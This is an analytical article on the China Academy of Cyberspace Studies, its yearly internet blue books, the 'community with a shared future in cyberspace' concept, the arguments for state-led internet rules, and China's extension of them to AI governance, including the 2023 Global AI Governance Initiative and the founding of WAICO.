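# The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies on a Shared Future in Cyberspace and Global AI Rules

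## What the academy is and what it publishes

The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies (CACS) is a Beijing research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It compiles two yearly reports on the internet, one about China and one about the world. It also promotes Chinese proposals for who should make the rules for the internet and artificial intelligence. Those proposals draw on the phrase "community with a shared future in cyberspace", which China's president, Xi Jinping, introduced in 2015. It means an internet that sovereign, equal states govern jointly and develop for the benefit of all. According to *community of shared future in cyberspace*, an entry by the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, China's leaders present the idea as their alternative to Western-dominated models of internet governance.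 CACS explains and publicises the idea, but other bodies issued most of the documents that define it.

### The institute, its parent and its stage

English texts translate CACS's Chinese name, 中国网络空间研究院, in different ways. Its English-language books have "Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies" on the title page, while other texts use "China Academy of Cyberspace Studies". The foreword to one of the books is signed "China Academy of Cyberspace".

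CACS describes itself most fully in the note on the editor in its *World Internet Development Report 2017* (2018). There it calls itself "directly affiliated" to the CAC and says its purpose is to support strategic planning, policy and decision making with theory, research, information and technology. Its research institutes work on online content, cybersecurity, international cyberspace governance, and "informatization", the Chinese policy term for bringing digital technology into the economy and public administration. The note in the *China Internet Development Report 2021* lists the same four fields.

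The US-China Business Council, in *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), describes the academy's parent body, the CAC, as China's central internet regulator and censor, set up in 2011 to tighten the state's management of the internet. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi chairs.

CACS presents its main publications at the World Internet Conference (WIC), held annually in the town of Wuzhen since 2014. In July 2022 the WIC also became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Its six founders were the mobile operators' association GSMA, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, the research centre Zhijiang Lab, and two Chinese technical bodies, one for responding to network emergencies and one for administering internet names and addresses. By the end of 2024 it had more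 than 170 members, both organisations and individuals, from over 30 countries and regions, according to China Daily (2024). A WIC notice in China Daily (2025) identifies Zhuang Rongwen as both chair of the WIC and director of the CAC, the regulator to which CACS belongs.

CACS exists to support the regulator's policy, so it is very unlikely to publish a study concluding that the policy is mistaken. In the foreword to its *China Internet Development Report 2018* (2020), it openly names Xi's thoughts on "cyber power" (China's strength in cyberspace) as the guideline for compiling the book and as its "main thread". It also promises accuracy and objectivity, with data from government agencies, industry and research institutes. The two aims can be compatible when counting broadband lines, but they are much harder to reconcile in the last chapter, where one section heading calls the building of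 the shared-future community "An Irresistible Trend". That is the official position. Readers can rely on CACS to report it faithfully, but they need other evidence to judge whether it is true.

### Three terms

Three terms are central to the dispute over internet rules. *Multilateral governance* means that governments decide, usually through the United Nations. *Multistakeholder governance* means that companies, technical experts and civil society take part in decisions alongside governments. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, works this way. *Cyber sovereignty* is the claim that each state has the right to govern the internet within its territory and to take an equal part in making international rules. China's Foreign Ministry and the CAC made sovereignty one of the four basic principles of their joint strategy for international cooperation,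 along with peace, shared governance and shared benefits. China Daily published the bilingual text as *网络空间国际合作战略(全文)* (2017).

A fourth phrase that causes confusion is "multiparty participation", which Chinese documents often call for and some English versions translate as "multi-stakeholder participation". In the 2018 China report, CACS says that governments, international organisations, internet businesses, technical communities, civil organisations and individual citizens should be involved. Advocates of multistakeholder governance would list almost the same groups, but they differ from CACS on who should make the final decision.

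### The blue books

CACS has led the drafting of the *China Internet Development Report* and the *World Internet Development Report*, known together as the blue books, every year since 2017. Zhong (2023), in *China's Vibrant Internet Development Benefits World*, described that year's pair as mainly the work of CACS, with contributions from Chinese government departments and from foreign think tanks and research institutions. The academic publisher Springer issues English translations jointly with a Beijing publishing house, but they come late. The world report for 2022 appeared in English in 2024.

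The 2018 China volume is fairly representative in scope, with eight chapters on infrastructure, technology, the digital economy, government data, online content, cybersecurity, law and international governance. The content chapter, titled "Cleaner Cyberspace", begins with the growing influence of "positive publicity", so CACS treats shaping opinion as part of internet development, along with fibre networks and chips.

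The tenth pair of reports came out in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. The China volume has ten chapters and about 120,000 Chinese characters, and the world volume has nine chapters and about 110,000, according to the Chongqing news site Hualong Net (华龙网), in *在乌镇，遇未来｜《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026). Each volume opens with a general chapter on the state of the internet and its likely course, followed by chapters on individual subjects.

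The CAC's announcement, which Xinhuanet (新华网) republished as *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), sets out the guiding ideas. For the China volume, it starts with Xi's thought on cyber power as "scientific guidance", along with recent Party decisions and a speech by Xi to the Politburo. It then turns to the steps that regions and ministries are taking under the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, and to progress in AI. The first feature it lists for the world volume is the latest results of countries "joining hands" to build the shared-future community, followed by a survey of the continents and an account of AI.

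According to the announcement, the past year's cooperation among international organisations and major countries moved the shared-future community into a new stage. By that reasoning, a treaty on cybercrime or a deal on data flows counts as progress for Xi's concept whether or not the parties had it in mind. Almost any cooperation would seem to count, so the claim of growing success is nearly impossible to test from the blue books alone.

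Hualong Net reports that core digital industries made up at least 10.5% of China's GDP in 2025. By the end of May 2026, 5G had reached 95% of administrative villages, and 69.5% of the rural population was online. China had more than 190 laws and regulations on the internet and 429 national cybersecurity standards. The market for AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) sold to businesses reached 21.2 billion yuan in 2025, roughly $3 billion. In *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局*, the Zhejiang Daily reporter Li (李, 2026) puts the market for "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, at about 915 billion yuan, up 20.4% from a year earlier. That is over forty times the size of the market for business AI agents, so the category is presumably very broad.

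In *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布*, a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, Wu (吴, 2026) writes that China consumed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level of two years before. Tokens are the small units of text that language models process. Wu also reports that 924 generative AI services had completed an official filing by June 2026. Li reports that the number given to reporters at the launch was 1,112 by the end of August.

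Wu cites a forecast from the world volume that AI will contribute $22.3 trillion to the global economy by 2030, or 3.7% of that year's world GDP. These figures cannot both be right as stated, because they imply a world economy of about $600 trillion in 2030, around five times its present size. The dollar figure makes more sense as a total over several years. The error may be in the news report rather than the book, but it is still a reason to check any blue-book figure against its original source before using it.

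Some of the findings are closer to restated policy goals than to measurements. In the 2026 China volume, CACS finds that mainstream opinion online has grown stronger over the past year, as Guangming Online (光明网) reports in *这部蓝皮书，透视中国互联网发展历程* (2026). In Party usage, "mainstream opinion" means opinion in line with the Party, and strengthening it is one of the goals of Chinese content policy.

At book launches, CACS's leaders mostly present official statistics in official vocabulary. In 2020 its head, Xia Xueping, said that the pandemic made it more important for people to "work together for a shared future" (China Daily, *China takes big internet strides*, 2020). In 2023 Xia said that the digital economy had grown from 11 trillion yuan to 50.2 trillion in ten years. In November 2026 an unnamed CACS representative promised research on major questions and cooperation with think tanks everywhere,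 repeating almost word for word a statement published the year before (China Daily, 2025).

### The country ranking

The world report also ranked countries for several years. CACS introduced its index in the 2017 edition, scoring 38 countries on six dimensions, and by 2023 the index covered 52 countries and regions. In 2020 the six dimensions were infrastructure, innovation capacity, industrial development, internet application, cybersecurity and cyberspace governance. By 2024 "digital economy" and "digital government" had replaced industrial development and internet application, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

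The United States came first and China second in 2020, in 2023 and again in 2024. Two Global Times reporters, Chen and Zhang (陈 and 张, 2024), in *世界互联网发展指数*, give the 2024 scores as 77.89 and 69.00, and they break down China's result:

| Dimension (2024) | China's rank |
|---|---|
| Information infrastructure | 7 |
| Digital technology and innovation | 5 |
| Digital economy | 2 |
| Digital government | 16 |
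| Cybersecurity | 25 |
| International governance of cyberspace | 2 |

CACS serves China's cybersecurity regulator, yet it ranked China twenty-fifth in cybersecurity, which counts against the view that it simply makes the numbers up. But China's second place overall is probably due in large part to the two dimensions in which it also came second. One of these is international governance, where CACS is grading its own government's diplomacy. The official announcements of the 2025 and 2026 editions mention no ranking.

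The 2023 edition has a different weakness. In 15 of 21 developing countries, including Laos, Myanmar and Angola, CACS found that internet use was growing faster than the average for selected developed countries. All 15 were partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. CGTN (2023), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the study attributed their progress to the initiative. But internet use can grow faster where few people are online than where nearly everyone already is, and most developing countries belong to the initiative. To show that the initiative had an effect, CACS would have needed to compare partners with similar countries outside it.

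### The 2026 call for papers

CACS also tries to bring outside scholars into the discussion. In May 2026 it invited papers on "jointly building a community with a shared future in cyberspace", together with the Xinhua Institute (the think tank of the state news agency), China Foreign Affairs University and the Digital & AI Academy of the World Internet Conference (WIC). The WIC's notice asked for 3,000 to 5,000 words in Chinese or English by 30 July.

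It suggested twelve topics. The first was the "contemporary value and global significance" of the shared-future idea. The others were:

- closing the digital divide
- the Digital Silk Road, the digital side of the Belt and Road
- international cooperation on AI capacity building
- growth of the digital economy
- online content governance and cybercrime
- data rules and cross-border data flows
- peace and security in cyberspace
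- a fairer system of cyberspace governance
- the rule of law online
- cultural exchange
- the responsibilities of young people

The list of suggested topics was open-ended, and a panel was to review the submissions. The organisers planned to present selected papers at international events such as the 2026 Wuzhen summit and to publish some in the *Chinese Journal of Cyberspace*. The theme takes the value of the concept as given, and none of the suggested topics covers whether governments should have the last word on internet rules, although an author could in principle have submitted a critical paper. Such papers would be good evidence of how scholars elaborate the idea, but not of how many accept it.

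### Who issued what

Because CACS promotes so many texts that it did not issue, the attributions are worth setting out in one place.

| Year | Document | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Speech proposing the shared-future community | Xi Jinping, at the second WIC |
| 2017 | International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace | Foreign Ministry and CAC |
| 2017 onward | Blue books | CACS, as lead drafter |
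| 2019 | Concept document on the shared-future community | WIC organising committee |
| 2020 | Initiative on the shared-future community | WIC organising committee |
| 2022 | White paper on the shared-future community | State Council Information Office |
| 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government |
| 2025 | Ten-year review of the shared-future community | "Institutes for Cyberspace Governance Studies" |
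| 2026 | Call for papers | CACS and three partners |

The World Internet Conference's 2025 review, *A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, appeared on the conference's website. Its closing line attributes the joint release to "Institutes for Cyberspace Governance Studies" without naming any of them. CACS has a research institute for this subject and would be an obvious candidate, but nothing in the document confirms that it took part, so it is safer to cite the review under the collective name.

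## The case for internet rules made by states

The documents about the shared-future community are mostly lists of principles, proposals and goals. None of their issuers sets out an argument with premises and a conclusion. The same reasoning recurs from 2015 onward, though, and at its strongest it goes roughly as follows:

1. The internet has tied countries together so closely that no state can deal with its dangers alone.
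2. Power over the internet is very uneven, and the strongest countries can use it against the rest.
3. Under the UN Charter all states are legally equal, and that equality extends to the internet.
4. Each state may therefore choose how to develop and regulate the internet on its own territory.
5. States should make the common rules jointly, with the UN as the main channel and with companies, experts and citizens taking part.

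Step 1 is hard to dispute. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2015) told the second World Internet Conference that no country could "stay aloof or immune" from the problem of cybersecurity. A gang in one country can defraud people on another continent, and the victims' police can do little without help from the gang's country.

The grievance in step 2 appears in *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2022), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. The paper accuses "certain countries" of using the internet to interfere in other countries' affairs and to steal and spy on a large scale. It calls this "cyber-hegemonism" and later accuses the United States by name of cyberattacks.

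China did depend heavily on foreign technology for years. *China's conception of cyber sovereignty* (Creemers, 2020) cites a Communist Party journal's 2014 estimate that 82% of servers and 95.6% of operating systems in the country were foreign. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed the extent of American surveillance. China is no longer an obvious underdog, since CACS itself ranks it second in the world. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and smaller countries could make the same complaint with better reason.

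The fullest defence of step 3 is in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019), by Wuhan University, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations. It quotes a declaration from the UN's 2003 summit on the information society, which calls policy authority over public internet issues "the sovereign right of States". It also quotes a UN expert group that concluded in 2013 that sovereignty applies to what states do with information technology. Because these are UN texts, the step does not rest on China's word. But the step is so general that two governments can accept it and still disagree about almost any particular case.

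Steps 4 and 5 both rest on equality, but they are in tension. Under step 4, countries should stay out of each other's internet policy. Under step 5, all countries should agree on common rules, which is only worth doing if the rules limit what each country does. And the more closely the internet connects countries, the fewer policies are purely domestic. The documents' solution is to let each state decide for itself as long as it does not harm the others. That seems reasonable, but somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and none of the documents names a body that could.

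The clearest text on who does what under step 5 is the concept document also called *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, by the organising committee of the World Internet Conference (2019). The committee gives governments "a critical and leading role". The UN and other intergovernmental organisations develop the international rules. Technical groups work on standards and offer guidance, companies innovate and obey the law, and citizens obey the law and watch their own behaviour online. The committee does not give the other participants a vote equal to that of governments.

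### What changed between 2015 and 2025

Most of these ideas predate Xi's speech. Creemers finds cyber sovereignty in a 2010 Chinese government white paper, and China and Russia sent the UN a proposed code of conduct for states in 2011. A Council on Foreign Relations blog post, *China's Internet Conference* (2015), identified only one new element in the speech, a call for an international convention on cyberterrorism. Xi's main contribution was to arrange the ideas in a fixed form and attach them to the phrase "shared future".

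He set out four principles for reforming internet governance: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He then made five proposals for action. Countries should build infrastructure so that more people can get online, use the internet for cultural exchange, develop the digital economy, cooperate on security, and create a fairer system of governance in which no single party is "calling the shots". The two lists are easy to mix up, and the China Media Project gives four of the five proposals as the concept's "essential principles".

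Xi has since regrouped the material twice. According to the World Internet Conference's ten-year review, he condensed it in 2017 into "four joint efforts". In 2023 he named three things that China calls for, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). Official English now calls these the "three advocates". Between the two came the four "communities" of the white paper. The lists line up fairly well:

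| Theme | 2015 proposals | 2017 joint efforts | 2022 communities | 2023 advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Infrastructure; digital economy | Advance development | Development | Put development first |
| Security | Cybersecurity | Maintain security | Security | Shared security |
| Governance | Fairer governance system | Take part in governance | Responsibility | Under security |
| Benefits | Under infrastructure and economy | Share the benefits | Shared interests | Under development |
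| Culture | Online cultural exchange | No heading | Under shared interests | Mutual learning among civilisations |

The themes hardly change. Sovereignty was the first of the four principles in 2015 and has remained a theme since, but in the 2023 speech Xi mentioned it under security, alongside his opposition to "bloc confrontation" and an arms race.

In his 2015 speech, Xi appealed to the UN Charter but did not call for the UN to be the main channel for rule-making. The longer 2019 concept document did, and it also objected to countries undermining each other's technology supply chains, which Xi had not mentioned.

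In November 2020 the same committee issued an initiative of twenty points, five for each of the four joint efforts (full text in China Daily, 2021). It presents the pandemic as a reason for urgency, and several points deal with public health emergencies and economic recovery. The initiative is more specific than the earlier documents. It says, for example, that companies should not install backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in their products and that countries should support UN negotiations on a cybercrime treaty. Point 14 includes artificial intelligence among several technologies that need rules.

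More than half of the 2022 white paper covers China's own internet and its digital diplomacy. In the part on the concept itself, the Information Office describes the four communities. A community of development would bring affordable internet services to developing countries. In a community of security, states would share information about threats and protect critical systems together. In a community of responsibility, all countries would jointly control cyberspace, mainly through the UN, with companies and citizens in supporting roles. A community of shared interests would spread the gains to small firms and vulnerable groups.

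The office ends with ten proposals, which cover sovereignty, peace, an open and non-discriminatory digital economy, critical infrastructure, the internet's core resources, cybercrime and terrorism, data, a fairer governance system, online civility, and shared benefits. Most restate or extend points made between 2015 and 2020. The office goes furthest beyond the 2015 speech in its proposal on data, where it treats data as a factor of production and asks countries to make their different data protection rules work together.

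The 2025 review changes little in the reasoning. It rejects the view that cyberspace is an "ungoverned global common", and adds goals for AI, for sturdier infrastructure and for giving developing countries more say. It also claims that the concept has become "a scientific system" and "an international consensus". It can point to one concrete result, the cybercrime convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and China signed in October 2025. It reports no such success for the cyberterrorism convention that Xi proposed in 2015.

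At the Wuzhen summit in November 2026, Premier Li Qiang repeated the call to build the community, as 闫 (2026) reported in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision of open, inclusive AI*. The conference also launched a plan to support projects on the concept. According to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, the plan will back research, events and publishing, so its role for now is to spread the idea.

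### A worked example: losing a top-level domain

The most concrete fear in any of these documents, in Proposal 5 of the white paper, concerns top-level domains. A top-level domain is the last part of an internet name, such as ".com", or ".cn" for China and ".fr" for France. Computers find each other by number, so when someone types a name ending in ".cn", software has to look up the matching number. It first gets the location of the ".cn" directory from one of the internet's root servers, which hold the master list of top-level domains. It then looks up the site's number in that directory or in another one further down.

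If someone deleted ".cn" from the master list, Chinese websites would keep running, but most people could no longer reach them by name once the copies of the old entry stored around the world expired. Email to ".cn" addresses would fail too. ICANN, which coordinates the list, is based in California, so American law applies to it. At least in theory, a court order or sanctions law in one country could therefore cut off another country's domain.

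The Information Office asks for a guarantee that the institutions running the system will not threaten any country's top-level domain because of "jurisdictional demands" from elsewhere, and that no "political or human factors" will interrupt the service. It names neither ICANN nor the United States. As a remedy, it proposes that the international community jointly manage the core resources and distribute them fairly. The twenty-point initiative had already asked for this, but without the legal reasoning.

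The danger is technically real, and a country that could lose its domain through foreign law has good reason to want protection. But the office does not say which body would manage the list, how it would make decisions, or what would stop a majority of governments from doing what a single government might do now. China was more specific in the past when, according to Creemers, it proposed putting ICANN or its functions under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. It later supported the transfer of oversight from the US government to ICANN itself, according to the 2025 review. ICANN remained under American law after the transfer, which is presumably why the white paper still raises the matter.

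The office also recommends faster adoption of IPv6, a newer numbering system that allows far more internet addresses. IPv6 relieves the address shortage, but adopting it would not change who can edit the list of names.

### Sovereignty as a bundle of rights

The three think tanks behind the 2019 sovereignty paper usefully separate the several meanings of "sovereignty". Zhang Li, a professor at one of the three, said the aim was to "clear misunderstandings" abroad about the concept and China's reasons for promoting it, as Zhou and Wang (2019) reported in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace paper unveiled*. Zhang also invited disagreement.

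The think tanks name four rights of states. Independence is the right to choose a path of development and internet policies without outside interference. Equality is the right to take part in making international rules on the same footing as other states. Jurisdiction allows a state to pass laws on the infrastructure, users, behaviour and information within its territory, administer them, and try cases in its courts. Self-defence allows lawful measures against attacks from outside, within the limits of the UN Charter.

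A year later the same three institutions published a second version of *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), which added obligations for states. Under these, a state should not break into another state's critical systems, interfere in its internal affairs, or knowingly let anyone use its own territory for cyber activities that undermine another country's security. It should also protect the lawful rights of people and organisations under its jurisdiction. These duties fill a gap, because a state's right to be left alone means little unless other states have a duty to respect it.

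The new version also allows a state to exercise jurisdiction beyond its territory when this is "necessary and reasonable" and the activity has a "genuine and substantial connection" with the state. Yet it also condemns countries that impose "long-arm jurisdiction", and gives no test for telling the two apart.

The domain example raises a deeper problem for the argument from sovereignty, because ICANN is based in the United States. By the think tanks' own definition, a state has supreme authority over the internet bodies in its territory. Applied consistently, this gives the United States the power that the white paper complains about. To protect ".cn", states would have to agree that some shared resources lie outside the ordinary authority of the country that hosts them. The call for joint management may well imply this, but it then has to rest on interdependence and fairness, since territorial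 sovereignty supports the host country's control.

### Censorship and the reply about order

Independence and jurisdiction together give a state the right to decide what its people may read and write online. Critics have objected to this from the start. Capital FM (2015), a Kenyan broadcaster, reported that rights campaigners had denounced the Wuzhen conference as part of a push to promote "Internet sovereignty". China was blocking Facebook, Twitter and Google at the time, though not for conference participants.

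Creemers describes how filters at China's international gateways block foreign websites that support the Tibetan or Uyghur cause or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, along with critical news outlets and pornography. Separate rules keep foreign companies out of online news. In his reading, cyber sovereignty involves rejecting universal rights to free expression and access to information. If that is correct, step 4 of the argument makes censorship a right of the state and foreign criticism of it a form of interference.

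Xi answered this objection in the 2015 speech, and the white paper repeats his answer almost word for word. He said that freedom is the purpose of order and that "order is the guarantee for freedom". He added that users have a right to exchange ideas and express their minds, and that the law protects all users' interests.

This argument has considerable merit. Laws against online threats, fraud and constant harassment can make the people who face them freer to speak. Almost every government restricts some material, such as images of child abuse. A defender of the Chinese position can reasonably argue that countries differ only over what to restrict, and that each society should decide this for itself.

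But the reply shows only that freedom needs some order, not that any particular restriction makes people freer. In the white paper, the Information Office lists action against fraud and cyberbullying among the same successes as the growth of "mainstream public opinion", and it reports with satisfaction that the Party's voice has become the strongest on the Chinese internet. Removing a swindler's advertisement protects other users, but blocking a critical newspaper deprives people of the chance to read it, and it is unclear whose freedom that protects. That kind of restriction needs a separate defence, which the documents do not contain.

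They also leave open who decides when order has gone too far. The obligations added in 2020 include a duty to promote "openness and freedom", but only while ensuring order, security and development. The rights that a state must protect are "lawful" ones, under laws the state itself writes. The texts provide no independent judge for a citizen who thinks a law goes too far, and under the right of independence, foreigners must stay out of the matter. The 2019 concept document and the 2020 initiative omit the sentence about freedom. In the concept document, "good order" has become a matter of fair relations between states, and individual citizens are mostly expected to obey the law and behave responsibly.

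Some Chinese writers have treated the problem as real. Hao Yeli, a retired major general, wrote in a 2017 essay published by the US National Defense University's NDU Press that cyber sovereignty is in tension with human rights, and that states, citizens and the international community each routinely ignore the interests of the other two. The three think tanks cite a 2016 declaration by the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) in support of sovereignty. The passage they quote lists respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms alongside sovereign equality, so their own evidence does not support treating sovereignty as the only principle that counts.

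The objection weakens step 4 the most. A government could hold that states owe their citizens free speech and still think the United States has too much power over the internet's core systems. As Creemers notes, India also proposed handing internet governance to the ITU, so China is not the only country to complain about unequal power.

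## How the argument was extended to AI

In October 2023 the Chinese government issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of proposals that applies much of the reasoning about the internet to artificial intelligence. The twenty-point initiative of 2020 had only included AI among several technologies that needed rules. Within three years of the 2023 initiative, China and 37 other countries had founded an international organisation for AI.

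The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, states its aim as a "community with a shared future for mankind". This is Xi's general foreign policy slogan, and the cyberspace community is one branch of it. CACS did not issue the Initiative, and the word "cyberspace" does not appear in it, but writers on the shared-future community in cyberspace later presented it as part of that idea's history.

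### The eleven proposals

Seven of the eleven proposals fall into five groups:

| Subject | What China proposes | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI obey the laws of the countries they serve; nobody uses AI to interfere in another state's affairs | Old |
| Equal development | Equal rights to develop and use AI; no exclusive blocs or supply-chain barriers; open-source sharing | Mostly old |
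| Testing and control | Tests matched to the level of risk; systems that stay under human control | New |
| Privacy, fairness and ethics | Protection of personal data; no biased data or algorithms; ethical review | Data protection old, the rest largely new |
| Who makes the rules | A larger voice for developing countries; talks at the UN on an AI institution | Old, except for the institution |

The other four are broader calls for countries to develop AI for human wellbeing, prevent its misuse by terrorists and criminals, seek consensus with wide participation, and use AI to reduce AI risks. The one on misuse also includes a call for major powers to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

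Under the sovereignty proposal, companies should follow the laws of the countries where they sell AI products, a duty that most governments would accept. A Chinese company selling a chatbot in Germany, for example, should follow German law. But China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". If a foreign chatbot accurately answered a question about a banned political party, governments would disagree about whether the answer was information or interference, and the proposal offers no way to settle the disagreement.

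AI also makes this kind of control harder. A censor can keep a list of forbidden websites, but a language model composes a new answer each time, so a government that wants to control the answers has to control the model. Chinese regulators already work this way. Their main concern is whether AI output follows state content rules and avoids politically sensitive topics, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which collects four China specialists' observations on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

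The proposal on equal development contains the main grievance. China says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, but American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the obvious target.

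The argument from sovereignty carries over least well here. A state mostly needs other states to leave it alone if it wants to govern its own part of the internet, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies in the world can make. Being left alone does not provide those chips, so China needs a stronger principle, that countries with the technology may not refuse to sell it. Sovereignty instead supports their right to refuse, because it lets the exporting state decide what leaves its territory, just as it leaves ICANN under American law.

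China has a better complaint about rules that reach beyond American territory. The United States also restricts what foreign companies may sell to China when their products depend on American technology. A Dutch or Taiwanese firm can reasonably ask why Washington should decide whom it supplies. But even if the United States dropped those restrictions, it could still refuse to export its own chips.

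The proposal on testing and control has no real counterpart in Xi's 2015 principles. China suggests sorting AI systems by risk and demanding more of the dangerous ones, so a program controlling a power grid would face stricter tests than a spelling checker. The proposal also calls on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, keep them open to review and tracing, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The internet documents needed no such rule because websites do not act on their own. Many Western governments would agree with the proposal, and the European Union's AI law also sorts systems by risk. The proposal leaves open where the risk levels begin, who does the testing, and what happens to a system that fails.

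On privacy, China opposes the "illegal collection and use" of personal information. The scope of this position depends on national law, because each state sets its own limits on how much it may collect about its citizens. The proposals on fairness and ethics depend less on national law. They call for developers to avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender at every stage from data collection to use, and for ethical review and clear lines of responsibility.

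Finally, China wants developing countries to have more say, and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative's list is not binding. It follows the words "we would like to suggest", and the Initiative has no signatories, deadlines, inspections or penalties. A government can endorse it without changing what it does, so many endorsements would be weak evidence that countries agree on the hard questions.

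### AI in the shared-future literature

The World Internet Conference's ten-year review, written by unnamed institutes, has a chapter that applies Xi's "three advocates" to AI one by one. In the chapter, putting development first means spreading AI to more countries, shared security means having mechanisms for AI safety, and mutual learning among civilisations means recognising each other's ethical standards.

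The institutes' most specific idea is a set of standards for a system's whole life cycle, "from algorithm design and model training to application deployment and risk assessment". Countries would agree on these through multilateral consultation at the UN and in similar forums. Covering the whole cycle makes sense because a fault that enters during training may show up only after release, when nobody outside the company can trace it. But the institutes use almost the same wording to propose data standards, which would run from collection to application, and they don't say what either set of standards would require.

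The academy also claims that an open, secure and inclusive AI landscape "cannot be achieved without" the shared-future vision. It gives no argument for this claim, which seems unlikely to be true, since two governments could agree on a test for dangerous models even if neither had heard of the concept.

The review is more concrete about China's own rules, listing regulations on recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and the labelling of synthetic content. It also reports that developers had filed or registered over 800 large models and related applications with local authorities. The institutes offer these rules as "Chinese Solutions", which suggests that they see domestic regulation as a possible model for other countries.

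CACS itself has said less about AI rules. *Blaubücher der Welt-Internet-Konferenz 2026 veröffentlicht* (Chen, 2026) summarises its latest world report for a German-language Chinese state website. According to Chen, CACS finds that uneven regional development and a new digital divide are getting worse, and says that China favours a global mechanism for governing AI and better rules for supervising it. The only topic that names AI in the 2026 call for papers is capacity building, which means helping countries that lack the skills, computing power and data to use AI on their own terms.

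State media connect the two sets of proposals much more firmly. Just before the November 2026 Wuzhen summit, the state news agency Xinhua published an article on the shared-future community that listed the Global AI Governance Initiative and three later AI plans among China's contributions. The summit's theme also linked open-source AI to building the community.

### From a UN resolution to an organisation in Shanghai

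China's first success after the Initiative came on 1 July 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed by consensus with American support. The resolution is a recommendation. It shows that hardly any government objects to helping poorer countries with AI, which is much easier to agree on than who should make the rules. In 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, welcomed the resolution and backed a core role for the UN, as gmt8press (2025) reported.

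On 26 July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The full text, published by Xinhua as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the idea that AI can be an "international public good". Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, describes the plan as the step from principles to practical cooperation, with a focus on capacity building, technical exchanges, standards, talent and dialogue. Xiao, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that many developing countries need AI for health care and farming sooner than they need rules for the most advanced models. That is plausible, though a country that adopts a powerful foreign model is also exposed to its faults.

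Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a similar view a year later. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), they find that governance has moved from statements of principle to institutions and projects. They also warn that technology alliances and export controls, with no exception for China's, leave smaller countries less room to choose their own policies.

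On the day the Action Plan came out, the Chinese government also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (CGTN, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), they included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

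Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July, CCTV reported: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, equal to about a fifth of the UN's membership.

WAICO was still being set up at that point. China's national legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and three days later Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it. He promised that China would push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

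The powers of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) look modest. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions a power to inspect models, bind members or punish them, and neither describes how members will vote.

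Standards can still matter a great deal even without legal force. If many countries buy equipment and train engineers around one set of specifications, switching to another becomes expensive, and whoever wrote the specifications has an advantage for years.

WAICO is also in tension with China's earlier position. The shared-future documents make the UN the main channel for international rules, and the 2023 Initiative placed the discussion of a new AI institution within the UN framework. WAICO is outside the UN and has its headquarters in China, which proposed it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of the Initiative, and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

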